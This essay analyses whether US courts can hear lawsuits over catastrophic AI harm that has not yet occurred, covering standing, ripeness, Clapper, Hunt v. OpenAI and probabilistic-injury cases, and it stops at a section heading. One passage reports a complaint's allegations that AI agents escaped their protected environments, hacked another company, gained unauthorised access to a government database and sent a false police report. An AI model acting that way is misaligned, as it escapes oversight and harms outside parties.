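# Can Courts Hear Lawsuits over Catastrophic AI Harm That Has Not Happened?

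## What a court requires before it hears a case

A dispute is justiciable if it is of a kind, and at a stage, that a court may decide. In the United States, the rules for federal courts come from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". FindLaw's *Justiciability Doctrines* lists four main doctrines that judges have drawn from those words: standing, ripeness, mootness and the political question doctrine. Erwin Chemerinsky's *The Federal Judicial Power* adds the ban on advisory opinions, which bars federal courts from answering legal questions that don't arise from a real dispute.

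These rules now matter for AI because people have begun to sue over catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a lawyer's suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. In November 2026, a group of nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to block five companies from developing AI models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

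A simpler, invented suit shows where each rule applies. Suppose a Nevada resident learns that a California company is about to train its next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). She believes that the company cannot control such a model and that the model may kill her and everyone else. She asks a judge to stop the training.

### The complaint

A plaintiff begins a lawsuit by filing a complaint. According to *Civil Cases*, the U.S. Courts' guide for the public, the complaint describes her injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction (the power to decide the case) and asks for relief. She can cite many warnings, including some from the AI industry. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 names "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.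 The injury is harder to describe because nothing has happened to her yet.

Many plaintiffs seek damages, which are money. Compensatory damages pay for a loss such as a hospital bill or missed wages, and punitive damages punish the wrongdoer and warn others. The Nevada resident has not yet suffered a loss, so she needs an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

The U.S. Courts guide for journalists explains that injunctions differ in how quickly a court can issue them and how long they last. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but the order lasts at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice and can last until a hearing or, sometimes, until after trial. A court grants a permanent injunction only if the plaintiff wins. If the company plans to start training next month, the preliminary injunction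 matters most, because the model may exist long before a verdict. The plaintiff could also seek a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights but would not order the company to stop training.

She also has to choose a court. Federal courts hear civil cases about the Constitution or federal law, cases in which the US government is a party, and disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000. She might sue for negligence or for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as health or safety. Both claims usually rest on state law, so to sue in federal court she would rely on the fact that she and the company are in different states.

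A plaintiff could instead file in a state court, which Article III does not bind. Many state courts apply similar tests of their own and can find federal rulings persuasive, but they do not have to follow them. Some states even let their courts give advisory opinions. A state court may therefore hear a complaint that a federal court would dismiss.

### The motion to dismiss

In federal court, a defendant generally has 21 days to answer a complaint and can ask the judge to dismiss the case before answering. Nobody has produced evidence at this point, and the judge mostly takes the facts in the complaint as true and considers whether the case can go on. Rule 12(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* lists the available defences, with lack of jurisdiction separate from failure to state a claim. The company will probably raise both and start with standing.

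Standing is the requirement that the person suing has a personal injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. The case usually cited is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group had challenged a regulation under which federal agencies no longer had to consult the Interior Department about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of its members swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to return, hoping to see the Nile crocodile, the Asian elephant and the leopard. When lawyers asked one of them, Amy Skilbred, when she would return to Sri Lanka, she said she did not know, but that it would not be the next year because of the civil war there.

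The Court held that this was not an injury in fact, which is a harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. Intentions to return "some day" did not make the harm imminent. Justice Scalia conceded in a footnote that imminence is somewhat elastic, but he still required an injury that is "certainly impending". The Nevada resident cannot say when her catastrophe would happen either, and the company will certainly compare her to the plaintiffs in that case. The comparison is not exact, because her danger does not depend on her taking a trip.

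The defendant will also argue that the plaintiff's fear of extinction is a generalized grievance, which is a complaint that she shares with the public at large and that does not affect her personally. Federal courts do not hear such complaints. Extinction would affect her personally, but in the same way as everyone else, and much of the later argument is about whether that matters.

Standing also requires traceability, a link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. The injury must not result from the independent action of a third party who is not in court. If the resident fears that a terrorist will misuse the model, or that a less careful rival will copy it, the company can argue that the terrorist or the rival would be responsible for the harm.

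The remaining part is redressability, the likelihood that a court order would prevent, reduce or compensate for the injury. Four of the justices in *Lujan* found that the plaintiffs had not shown this either. The American aid agency had funded less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project, and the plaintiffs had produced nothing to show that the project would stop, or do less harm, without that money. An AI company can easily adapt this argument, because if a judge stops one developer, its competitors can keep training their own systems.

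A court also requires that a suit come at the right time. A dispute is ripe when it has developed far enough for a court to decide it. This suit may not be ripe, because the model does not exist yet, nobody has tested it, and the company may still change its design or safeguards. A suit becomes moot if the dispute ends after the suit has begun. If the company cancels or finishes the training run, there is no training left for a court to stop. Judges allow exceptions to mootness, partly so that a defendant cannot end a suit by manoeuvre. Even so, the resident has a narrow window in which to sue, because her claim could go from unripe to moot within a few months.

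The company can also invoke the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave certain issues to the elected branches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the factors that the Supreme Court identified in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) include a constitutional text that commits the issue to another branch, a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it, and the impossibility of deciding it without first making a kind of policy choice that judges should not make. The company would argue that Congress should decide how much risk of disaster is acceptable in return for the benefits of a new model.

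A judge who grants the motion on any of these grounds has ruled only that the court may not hear the claim. The judge has not decided whether the company is careless or the model dangerous. For example, the news outlets Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, claiming that it had removed copyright information from their articles and trained ChatGPT on them. Judge Colleen McMahon found no "concrete injury-in-fact" (JURIST, *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI*, 2024). She dismissed the case without prejudice, so the outlets could file again and try to show standing (Nover, *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court*).

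Elon Musk's X.AI lost its suit against OpenAI on a different ground, failure to state a claim. This means that even if the alleged facts are true, the law gives no remedy for them. A Federal Bar Association (2011) article describes such a dismissal as ending a case on its merits. X.AI accused OpenAI of encouraging new employees to steal trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin considered the accusation itself and held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Her order did not let X.AI amend its complaint again, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

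If the Nevada resident loses on standing, she can try to allege a stronger injury or take the same claim to a state court. A stronger account of her injury will not help if a judge rules that training a dangerous model is not negligence or a nuisance.

### The evidence

If the plaintiff survives the motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. In a suit about AI risk, discovery could matter nearly as much as the result, because the company might have to produce and explain its internal safety tests. That is one reason both sides would fight so hard over the motion.

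A plaintiff must continue to show standing after the judge denies a motion to dismiss. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lujan* that a plaintiff must support each part of standing with the degree of evidence that the stage of the case requires. General allegations can be enough in a complaint. If either side then asks for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute needs one, the plaintiff must present specific facts in affidavits or other evidence. At trial, she must prove those facts if the defendant contests them. The conservationists in *Lujan* lost at summary judgment because their affidavits were not enough to show standing. A resident whose complaint survived on quotations from worried experts would later need more specific evidence of the danger to herself.

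In the few suits that reach trial, the plaintiff must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that her claims are more likely than not to be true. U.S. Courts describes this as proving that the defendant is responsible for the harm the plaintiff "has suffered", wording that suits ordinary cases but fits poorly when the harm has not happened. An AI company would argue that she must prove a catastrophe is more likely than not. She would reply that she need only prove it more likely than not that the company is running an unreasonable risk of one. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, her suit depends on which of them is right.

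### The order

If the plaintiff wins, the judge has to write an injunction that the company can obey and the court can enforce. An order to stop training would have to define which models it covers and what the company must show before it may resume, and somebody would have to check that the company complied. Doubts about what a judge can properly order ended *Juliana v. United States*, in which young people sought a court-ordered plan against climate change.

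### Why extinction is an unusual case

Turning a plaintiff away early usually does little harm. If the danger never materialises, the court has avoided a pointless trial. If it does, the injured person can return with an actual injury and collect damages. The prospect of paying those damages gives the company a reason to take care in the meantime. Courts can wait because money can make up for at least part of the loss.

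In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes using tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to reduce AI risk. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophic scenarios in which compensation "would not be feasible". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an enormous harm can make up most of the total even if it is unlikely. In an online discussion of the idea, Weil described the extreme case as one in which "no one is alive to sue or be sued", or in which the legal system has stopped working.

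Insurance does not help either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that governments have often stepped in where private insurers would not, with reinsurance for terrorism and indemnities for nuclear operators. But it concedes that governments too are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning that a court could not collect from them what it awarded.

If the Nevada resident is right about the danger, a judge who tells her to come back once the model has harmed her is rejecting her case for good. The usual assurance that a plaintiff can sue later does not hold for this one kind of harm. That does not prove the judge should hear her case now, since anyone can allege the end of the world, and the rules exist partly to keep courts from trying every such allegation.

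Writing in the magazine Noema, Weil imagines a lesser catastrophe in which an AI system kills one million people. Survivors and bereaved families could sue, courts would presumably still be operating, and no judge would doubt the injury, but the company could not pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of, which would be $20,000 for each of the million deaths.

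Actual insurance cover has been far smaller. By late 2025, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would come to $300 a death if a million people died. OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The leading developers are worth far more than they are insured for, but an AI company would probably lose its value after a disaster caused by its own product.

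A company's limited ability to pay also weakens deterrence. Weil argues in Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether the harm is even larger. He proposes punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm came close to being much worse, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still can. This remedy requires a near miss that injures someone who then sues. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability does not handle uninsurable risks well if such near misses are unlikely.

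Courts award damages, even in this form, only after somebody has been hurt. The Nevada resident wants an order before then, and it is an open question whether any legal theory allows a court to act on the risk before harm occurs.

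## The view that speculative AI harm does not belong in federal court

The most restrictive answer is that a federal court should not act on a risk of catastrophic AI harm when the person suing has no more at stake than her neighbours. People who hold this view can still think AI is dangerous, because they object to judges making the decision. Federal judges are unelected and serve for life. A judge who stopped a training run would be setting policy for the whole country after hearing from only two sides. Congress can hear from many more people, write one rule for every developer, and change it if it works badly.

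### Who should decide

Antonin Scalia set out this argument in a 1983 law review article, nine years before he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Lujan*. In his view, courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. Someone the government has singled out may have too few allies to get help through elections, so she needs a judge. But when a danger threatens everyone, the majority can elect representatives to deal with it.

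Much of this became binding law in *Lujan*. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, and an appeals court had read it as giving everyone a right to have federal agencies follow the Act's consultation procedure. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, holding that Congress and the President are responsible for protecting the public's interest in seeing the government obey the law, and that Congress cannot transfer that responsibility to the courts by letting anyone sue.

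The justices differed over how much of a personal stake the conservationists needed. Justice Kennedy, who voted against them, suggested that plane tickets or a definite date of return might have been enough. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought demanding such details was an empty formality.

### The chain of assumptions in *Clapper*

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how likely a future harm must be before someone can sue over it. A 2008 law had made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued on the day the law was enacted. Some represented terrorism suspects, and the group expected the government to listen to its calls overseas. An appeals court let the group sue because it found an "objectively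 reasonable likelihood" that this would happen.

By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a reasonable likelihood was not enough and that the injury had to be "certainly impending". Justice Alito wrote that the plaintiffs' fear depended on five assumptions:

1. The government would choose to target the foreigners with whom the plaintiffs communicated. The plaintiffs did not know whom it was targeting, and the law did not allow it to target the plaintiffs themselves.
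2. It would use the 2008 law to do so. It had other ways of listening, and if it used one of those, the plaintiffs could not blame the law they were challenging.
3. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, who must approve the government's procedures, would find that these met the law's safeguards and the Fourth Amendment.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the foreigners' communications.
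5. The plaintiffs would be taking part in the particular communications that it intercepted.

Each of these may sound likely, but if each had an 80% chance once the ones before it had come true, the chance of all five would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The Court did not do this calculation. It reasoned partly from its reluctance to guess how officials and other judges would use their discretion.

An AI company could draw up a similar list for the Nevada resident. She assumes that the company will finish a model capable of catastrophe, that its safeguards will fail, that the model or someone using it will then attempt something terrible, that nobody will stop the attempt in time, and that she will be among the victims. Her last assumption is much safer than the one about whose calls the government would intercept, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill her too. In that case, if each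 of the other four assumptions has an 80% chance of being right, the combined probability rises to about 41%. If the company has announced its plans, she also doesn't have to guess what they are. But experts disagree about the middle steps of the chain, and she has no accepted figures to offer for them.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* also argued that the law had already cost them money. Some had flown abroad to talk in person with people they no longer dared to phone. The Court accepted that these costs were real, but held that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not itself certainly impending. Otherwise anyone could weaken the test by paying for a precaution. A plane ticket might have helped the conservationists in *Lujan* because it would have exposed them to the harm, whereas in *Clapper* it showed only that the plaintiffs were afraid. The *Clapper*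 plaintiffs also had reason to take such precautions before 2008, because the government already had other means of surveillance. By the same reasoning, the Nevada resident would not gain standing by building a shelter or giving up her job to campaign against AI.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could hardly prove that secret surveillance affected them. Alito answered that they still had to prove it, and that a court should not hear a suit merely because nobody else could bring it. Within months, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed a great deal about surveillance under the 2008 law. A federal appeals court let a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation go ahead in 2017, although a later ruling ended it to protect state secrets. The *Clapper* plaintiffs were still alive when better evidence came out, but people turned away in a suit over catastrophic AI harm might not be.

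The standard in *Clapper* was also less absolute than the phrase "certainly impending" suggests. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and plaintiffs have relied on that footnote since.

### Doctors who objected to a drug

The Court was unanimous in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, but they argued that some women who took it would have complications, and that the doctors might have to treat those women, against their own consciences and at the expense of other patients.

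Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that if this were enough for standing, an emergency room doctor could challenge a higher speed limit because more crashes would bring in more patients. He also held that the associations could not gain standing by paying for research and campaigns against the FDA's decisions.

An AI safety researcher or a campaign group is in much the same position as the doctors. Kavanaugh wrote that standing "screens out" people with only a "general legal, moral, ideological, or policy objection", a passage the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii later quoted in *Hunt*. He said the doctors could take their objections to the FDA, the President, Congress or their fellow voters. The possibility that nobody could sue did not change his view, because the Court had long rejected what he called the "if not us, who?" argument.

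In all three of these cases, though, the plaintiffs were suing the government to overrule an agency or strike down a law. The worry about judges taking over the work of the other branches is greatest in such suits. The Nevada resident is suing a company, and judges have decided negligence and nuisance claims between private parties for centuries without taking over that work. The Supreme Court does apply the same standing test to private disputes, as it did in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man's suit against a website that had published false information about him. Still, the separation-of-powers argument is weaker here. It becomes somewhat stronger when the plaintiff asks for an order that would work like a national policy on AI.

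### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Tamlyn Hunt describes two years of work on Hawaii bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to require action before harm occurred. After the bills died early, he sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He wrote that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban, and that OpenAI should, among other things, restore its promise to devote 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research.

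Hunt made five claims under Hawaii law. He alleged that OpenAI's products had a defective design, that OpenAI had designed them negligently, and that it had failed to warn people of their risks. He also brought a public nuisance claim and a claim under the public trust doctrine, which obliges Hawaii to conserve its natural resources.

On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake dismissed the suit for lack of standing, relying on *Lujan*, *Clapper* and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. She began by quoting eight of Hunt's allegations, none of which was about anybody dying, and emphasising their tentative wording. Hunt had alleged that professional jobs "could" face disruption, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and "might" affect defence infrastructure. The rest were about the Hawaiian language, cultural practices, misinformation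 and inequality. She found the allegations conclusory, meaning that Hunt had asserted them without enough supporting fact, and held that they depended on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". She took that phrase from *Clapper* but did not go through the links in the chain as Alito had.

Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), he told the court that Hawaii's own courts had established the legal framework he needed. Otake replied that federal standing is stricter than Hawaii's. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer professional feared that the military's reliance on computers to detect an attack could start a nuclear war by mistake. Knowing more about a danger does not make someone more exposed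 to it, and the appeals court held that his "computer expertise" did not entitle him to sue.

Judge Otake also agreed with OpenAI that an order against one company would not solve the problem, because others with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt had pointed to OpenAI's market dominance and to *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's 2007 climate case, but Otake said that case was different because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to bring it. She noted that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that using AI carries certain risks.

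The public trust claim failed for a separate reason. The doctrine binds the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is neither. Hunt said government bodies across Hawaii used OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. Otake dismissed this claim permanently.

Otake gave Hunt until 8 October to rewrite the other four, since he could "conceivably" plead a real and personal injury. She warned him that if he failed again, she might not let him make another attempt. Courts usually read the complaints of people without lawyers generously, but Hunt would not get that help because he is a lawyer. OpenAI had also argued that AI regulation is a political question, and Otake declined to decide that point. She did not consider whether Hunt deserved an emergency order, because his amended complaint had replaced the one on which he based his original request, and he had not filed a new request.

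Hunt seems to have met the deadline. Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that on 9 October a federal judge in Hawaii told OpenAI to respond to an amended complaint and a request for an injunction. The notice does not name the case and calls the plaintiff a woman, but the court, the defendant and the date fit Hunt's case. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that a week later OpenAI argued that possible future harms were still not an injury and that keeping it out of Hawaii would not cure them. It is unclear how the judge then ruled.

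### *Cousart v. OpenAI* and the "town hall meeting"

Otake supported her decision with *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 ruling from the federal court in the Northern District of California. She described it, loosely, as the dismissal of a complaint "about AI's risks to humanity". Hughes (2024), in *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*, reported that the plaintiffs were software engineers who accused OpenAI of breaking privacy laws. They said that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken personal data from the web.

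Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft over web scraping, mostly because of how the complaint was written. He acknowledged that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024) reports that his order ran to two pages and gave them 21 days to file a revised complaint. A legal commentary on Mondaq, evidently about the same order, describes a complaint of nearly 200 pages that compared AI to nuclear weapons. The judge could hardly tell what the legal claims were, and he threatened to dismiss the case permanently if the next version was also full of policy arguments.

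*Cousart* is therefore weak support for the view that courts cannot hear a suit over catastrophic AI risk. The plaintiffs did not ask for protection from a catastrophe, and Chhabria objected to how the lawyers had written the complaint. A short complaint with a clear claim would avoid that problem. His remark does show how a busy judge may react to pages of warnings about humanity's future when the claim is about something else.

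### How far *Hunt* reaches

*Hunt* comes closer, but it is one trial judge's ruling, which other courts need not follow. Hunt had no outside lawyer, and most of the harms he described were economic or cultural. He quoted warnings from AI leaders about extreme risks but did not allege, step by step, how OpenAI's next model might kill him, and Otake did not have to decide whether such an account would be enough.

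He might have lost even with better lawyers. In April 2026 another judge of the same court, Helen Gillmor, dismissed a suit in which the U.S. Justice Department had tried to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies over climate change. The government had correctly predicted that Hawaii would sue, and Hawaii did so the day after the government filed its case. Gillmor still found that a prediction about how an unfiled lawsuit might turn out was "not a concrete injury-in-fact", according to Newsmax's *US Judge Rejects Trump Admin Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit* (2026).

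Hunt also sued before the AI incidents of 2026. The nonprofits now suing in San Francisco describe several of them in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also allege that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

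If these allegations are true, a plaintiff today could replace some of Hunt's claims about what could happen with actual events. She would have evidence that safeguards fail, which is one of the disputed links in her causal chain. But she would still have to connect a break-in at somebody else's company to a danger to her own life, and a judge who follows *Clapper* strictly would probably say she had not.

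### A danger to everyone

The main objection to the restrictive view is that it keeps the gravest harms out of court because they are so widespread. Residents of a town may sue a company that endangers them, but if the company endangers the whole world, it can argue that no plaintiff is affected differently from anyone else.

Supreme Court precedent does not go quite that far. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying organisation's finances, and explained that an injury can be concrete even when many people share it. It made a similar point about victims of mass injuries in a footnote in *Spokeo*. Otake faulted Hunt for not showing that AI would affect him differently from other residents. That may be a fair test for changes to Hawaii's economy or culture, but it is a poor one for a threat to his life, because his death would be a personal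 injury however many others also died. If a plaintiff squarely alleged extinction, a stronger argument for the restrictive view would be that the harm is uncertain and distant.

Defenders of the rule reply that elections exist for harms that fall on everyone. A danger to all voters gives all of them a reason to act, and legislators can regulate the whole industry, while a judge can reach only the companies in the case. Hunt's experience is awkward for this argument because he tried the legislature first. When OpenAI said that AI was a matter for Congress and the President, he wrote that he was not comfortable leaving it to either. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, that objection does not give him standing, because distrust of the elected branches is not an injury.

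There are better reasons to doubt the reply that voters can address the risk through elections. People abroad and people not yet born have no vote in American elections. Voters also cannot always count on their own state to act. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a White House effort to kill a Utah bill that would have made AI developers disclose their safety plans. Elections also work partly by letting voters punish a mistake after they have seen its results, which would be impossible after human extinction.

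A defender of this view can accept all this and still prefer legislatures. Lawmakers who let a bill die may have considered and rejected it, and supporters who then sued would be asking a judge to reverse that decision. They could also sue in one district after another until they found a judge who agreed, while the AI company would have to win every time. If that judge was wrong about the danger, the people who lost most from the model's delay, such as patients waiting for a drug it might have helped find, would not have been in court to object.

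## The view that a serious risk is already an injury

*Clapper* and *Hunt* treated the injury as something that had not happened yet, so the plaintiffs had to show that it was coming. A plaintiff can try to avoid that burden by arguing that the risk itself already injures her. If a man stores leaking explosives in his shed, his neighbour is worse off before anything explodes. She would pay to have them moved, and a buyer would offer less for her house. On this view, the Nevada resident has to prove that the company is exposing her, or is about to expose her, to a serious chance that the model will kill her, but she need not prove that it will.

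### The "substantial risk" test

The Supreme Court has accepted part of this argument. Footnote 5 of *Clapper* referred to cases in which a "substantial risk" of harm had reasonably led people to spend money to avoid it. Justice Alito added that the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* would fail the "substantial risk" test too.

The phrase "substantial risk" moved into the main text of an opinion in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group had accused an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and he complained to a state commission under a law against false campaign statements. He lost his seat and dropped the complaint, but the group wanted to make similar accusations in future elections. A unanimous Court let it challenge the law. Justice Thomas wrote that a threatened injury is enough if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial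 risk" that it will occur. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, reads *Driehaus* as treating the two phrases as interchangeable. The threat to the group was easy to believe because a panel of the commission had already found probable cause against it. The Court has never said what percentage counts as substantial.

A similar idea had already helped alfalfa farmers in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). They challenged a federal decision to lift restrictions on a genetically modified alfalfa because its genes might spread to their crops. The trial judge found a "reasonable probability" that this would happen. The Supreme Court held that the farmers could sue over the cost of guarding against contamination, even if the gene never reached their fields. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, but they could not show that the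 government was listening to them. The farmers, by contrast, were guarding against a crop that more than 3,000 growers had planted on some 220,000 acres in about two years without restrictions.

Lawyers also cite *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), though it is only a limited precedent for a lawsuit over a possible AI catastrophe. People living near two planned nuclear plants challenged a federal law that limited what the operators would have to pay after an accident. The Supreme Court let them sue but ruled against them on the merits. Chief Justice Burger based their right to sue on the effects of the plants' normal operation, such as heating two nearby lakes and releasing small amounts of radiation. He did not decide whether the chance of a nuclear accident would have been enough.

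### Mad cow disease and the sliding scale

In the Second Circuit's *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), Michael Baur, who worried about the meat he ate, challenged the Department of Agriculture's policy of allowing "downed" cattle, which are too ill to stand, into the food supply if they passed a veterinary inspection. Downed cattle are more likely than others to have mad cow disease, which can give people a fatal brain disease. But more than ten years of government testing had found no cases of mad cow disease in the United States, and the trial judge dismissed the suit as speculative.

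Two of the three appeal judges revived Baur's lawsuit. Judge Straub held that Baur's injury was his exposure to the risk, so only the exposure had to be imminent, not the illness. If the illness had to be imminent, almost nobody could bring a food safety case, because any one shopper is very unlikely to eat the contaminated portion. A week after the ruling, the Department announced the first American case of mad cow disease, and it soon banned downed cattle from human food.

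Straub reasoned that the probability needed for standing falls as the harm gets worse, so even a "moderate increase" in the risk of an incurable disease may be enough. He did not name a minimum probability. He took this sliding scale from *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit found standing based on an increased risk of forest fires after the Forest Service limited logging. The court wrote that the more drastic the injury, "the lesser the increment in probability necessary to establish standing".

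A sliding scale seems ideal for a plaintiff who fears extinction, since no harm is more severe. But it could also let anyone with a frightening theory sue. If a judge multiplied eight billion deaths by their probability, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would come to eight expected deaths. Judge Pooler, dissenting in *Baur*, compared the plaintiff's suit to one against NASA for not doing enough about meteorites.

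But plaintiffs ordinarily sue over harm to themselves, which limits how far the scale can slide. For standing, the Nevada resident's injury would be her own death. That is no worse for her than a fatal brain disease would have been for Baur, so she should get the same allowance he got and nothing extra for the other eight billion people. This limit makes the scale less useful to her, but a judge could then apply the scale without opening the court to every doomsday theory.

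She would also need facts like those that helped Baur. Government studies supported several of his allegations, and she could offer the company's own warnings instead. Straub stressed that the danger came from an established policy and did not depend on what unpredictable third parties might do. That reasoning favours a plaintiff who fears that the company will lose control of its model over one who fears that a terrorist will misuse it.

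Other parts of *Baur* are less helpful to the resident. Straub limited his ruling to food and drug safety, where Congress had passed laws specifically to reduce risk. A negligence or nuisance suit would not rest on such a law. Baur was also already eating beef, whereas the model that worries the resident does not exist, so she would have to argue that her exposure starts when training starts.

### Half a million members

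An association can sue if at least one of its members could, and a large association is more likely to have such a member. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with about 490,000 members, relied on this rule in a case that the same judges decided twice in one year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group argued that this would raise its members' risk of skin cancer.

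NRDC lost the first time, in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Randolph spread the group's estimate of ten extra deaths over 293 million Americans and 145 years and got a yearly risk of 1 in 4.2 billion per person, which he considered trivial. An industry expert had calculated that even if NRDC's members would otherwise live forever, the first such death among them could be expected only after about 12,000 years.

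Less than six months later, the D.C. Circuit withdrew that opinion. The EPA's expert had explained that lifetime risk was a more suitable measure than annual risk. Over a lifetime, each person's added chance of nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. Randolph now inferred that two to four of NRDC's members would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. NRDC still lost because the international decisions it wanted to enforce were not law in American courts.

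The danger had not changed between March and August. In a footnote to its first opinion, the D.C. Circuit had put an American's added chance of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million over 145 years, but the calculation behind that figure gives 1 in 21 million per year. Over the whole period, the chance is 1 in 146,500, close to the figures the court later accepted.

Randolph did not calculate the chance that at least one member would fall ill, but his figures are enough to do so. If each of *n* members has a probability *p* of illness, and the illnesses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 200,000 and 490,000 members, this is about 91%. With the EPA's figure, it is about 98%.

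The formula does not work for extinction, because the members' deaths would not be independent. Either all the members would die or none would, so the chance of at least one death is *p*, however many people join. The table uses a risk of 1 in 200,000 to each member.

| Members | Chance of at least one victim, independent risks | Chance of at least one victim, everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
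| 10,000 | 4.9% | 0.0005% |
| 490,000 | 91% | 0.0005% |

The average number of victims among 490,000 members is 2.45 in both columns. For skin cancer, that average is a fair guess at the actual number. For extinction, there is a tiny chance that all 490,000 members die and a near certainty that none do, so a judge could not infer from the average that two or three will die.

An association that sues over extinction therefore has no stronger claim to standing than one of its members suing alone. It must persuade the court that the risk to a single person is large enough. It may have a chance, since a 1% risk of extinction would be 2,000 times the individual risk in the NRDC case. But Randolph based his ruling on the number of cancers he expected among the members, so it is unclear whether he would have found a risk of 1 in 200,000 sufficient for one person suing alone.

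A catastrophe that kills only some people falls in between. Suppose an AI-designed pandemic has a 1% chance of happening and would kill one person in ten. Each member of the association then has a 0.1% chance of dying in it. A large association would almost certainly lose somebody if the pandemic happened, so its chance of losing at least one member is about 1%. Adding members cannot raise that chance above 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no pandemic happens.

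Correlation does help an association identify which of its members would be harmed. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the likelihood that some unidentified member would suffer harm. A group suing over extinction can name every member, because extinction would kill them all.

### Tyres and credit reports

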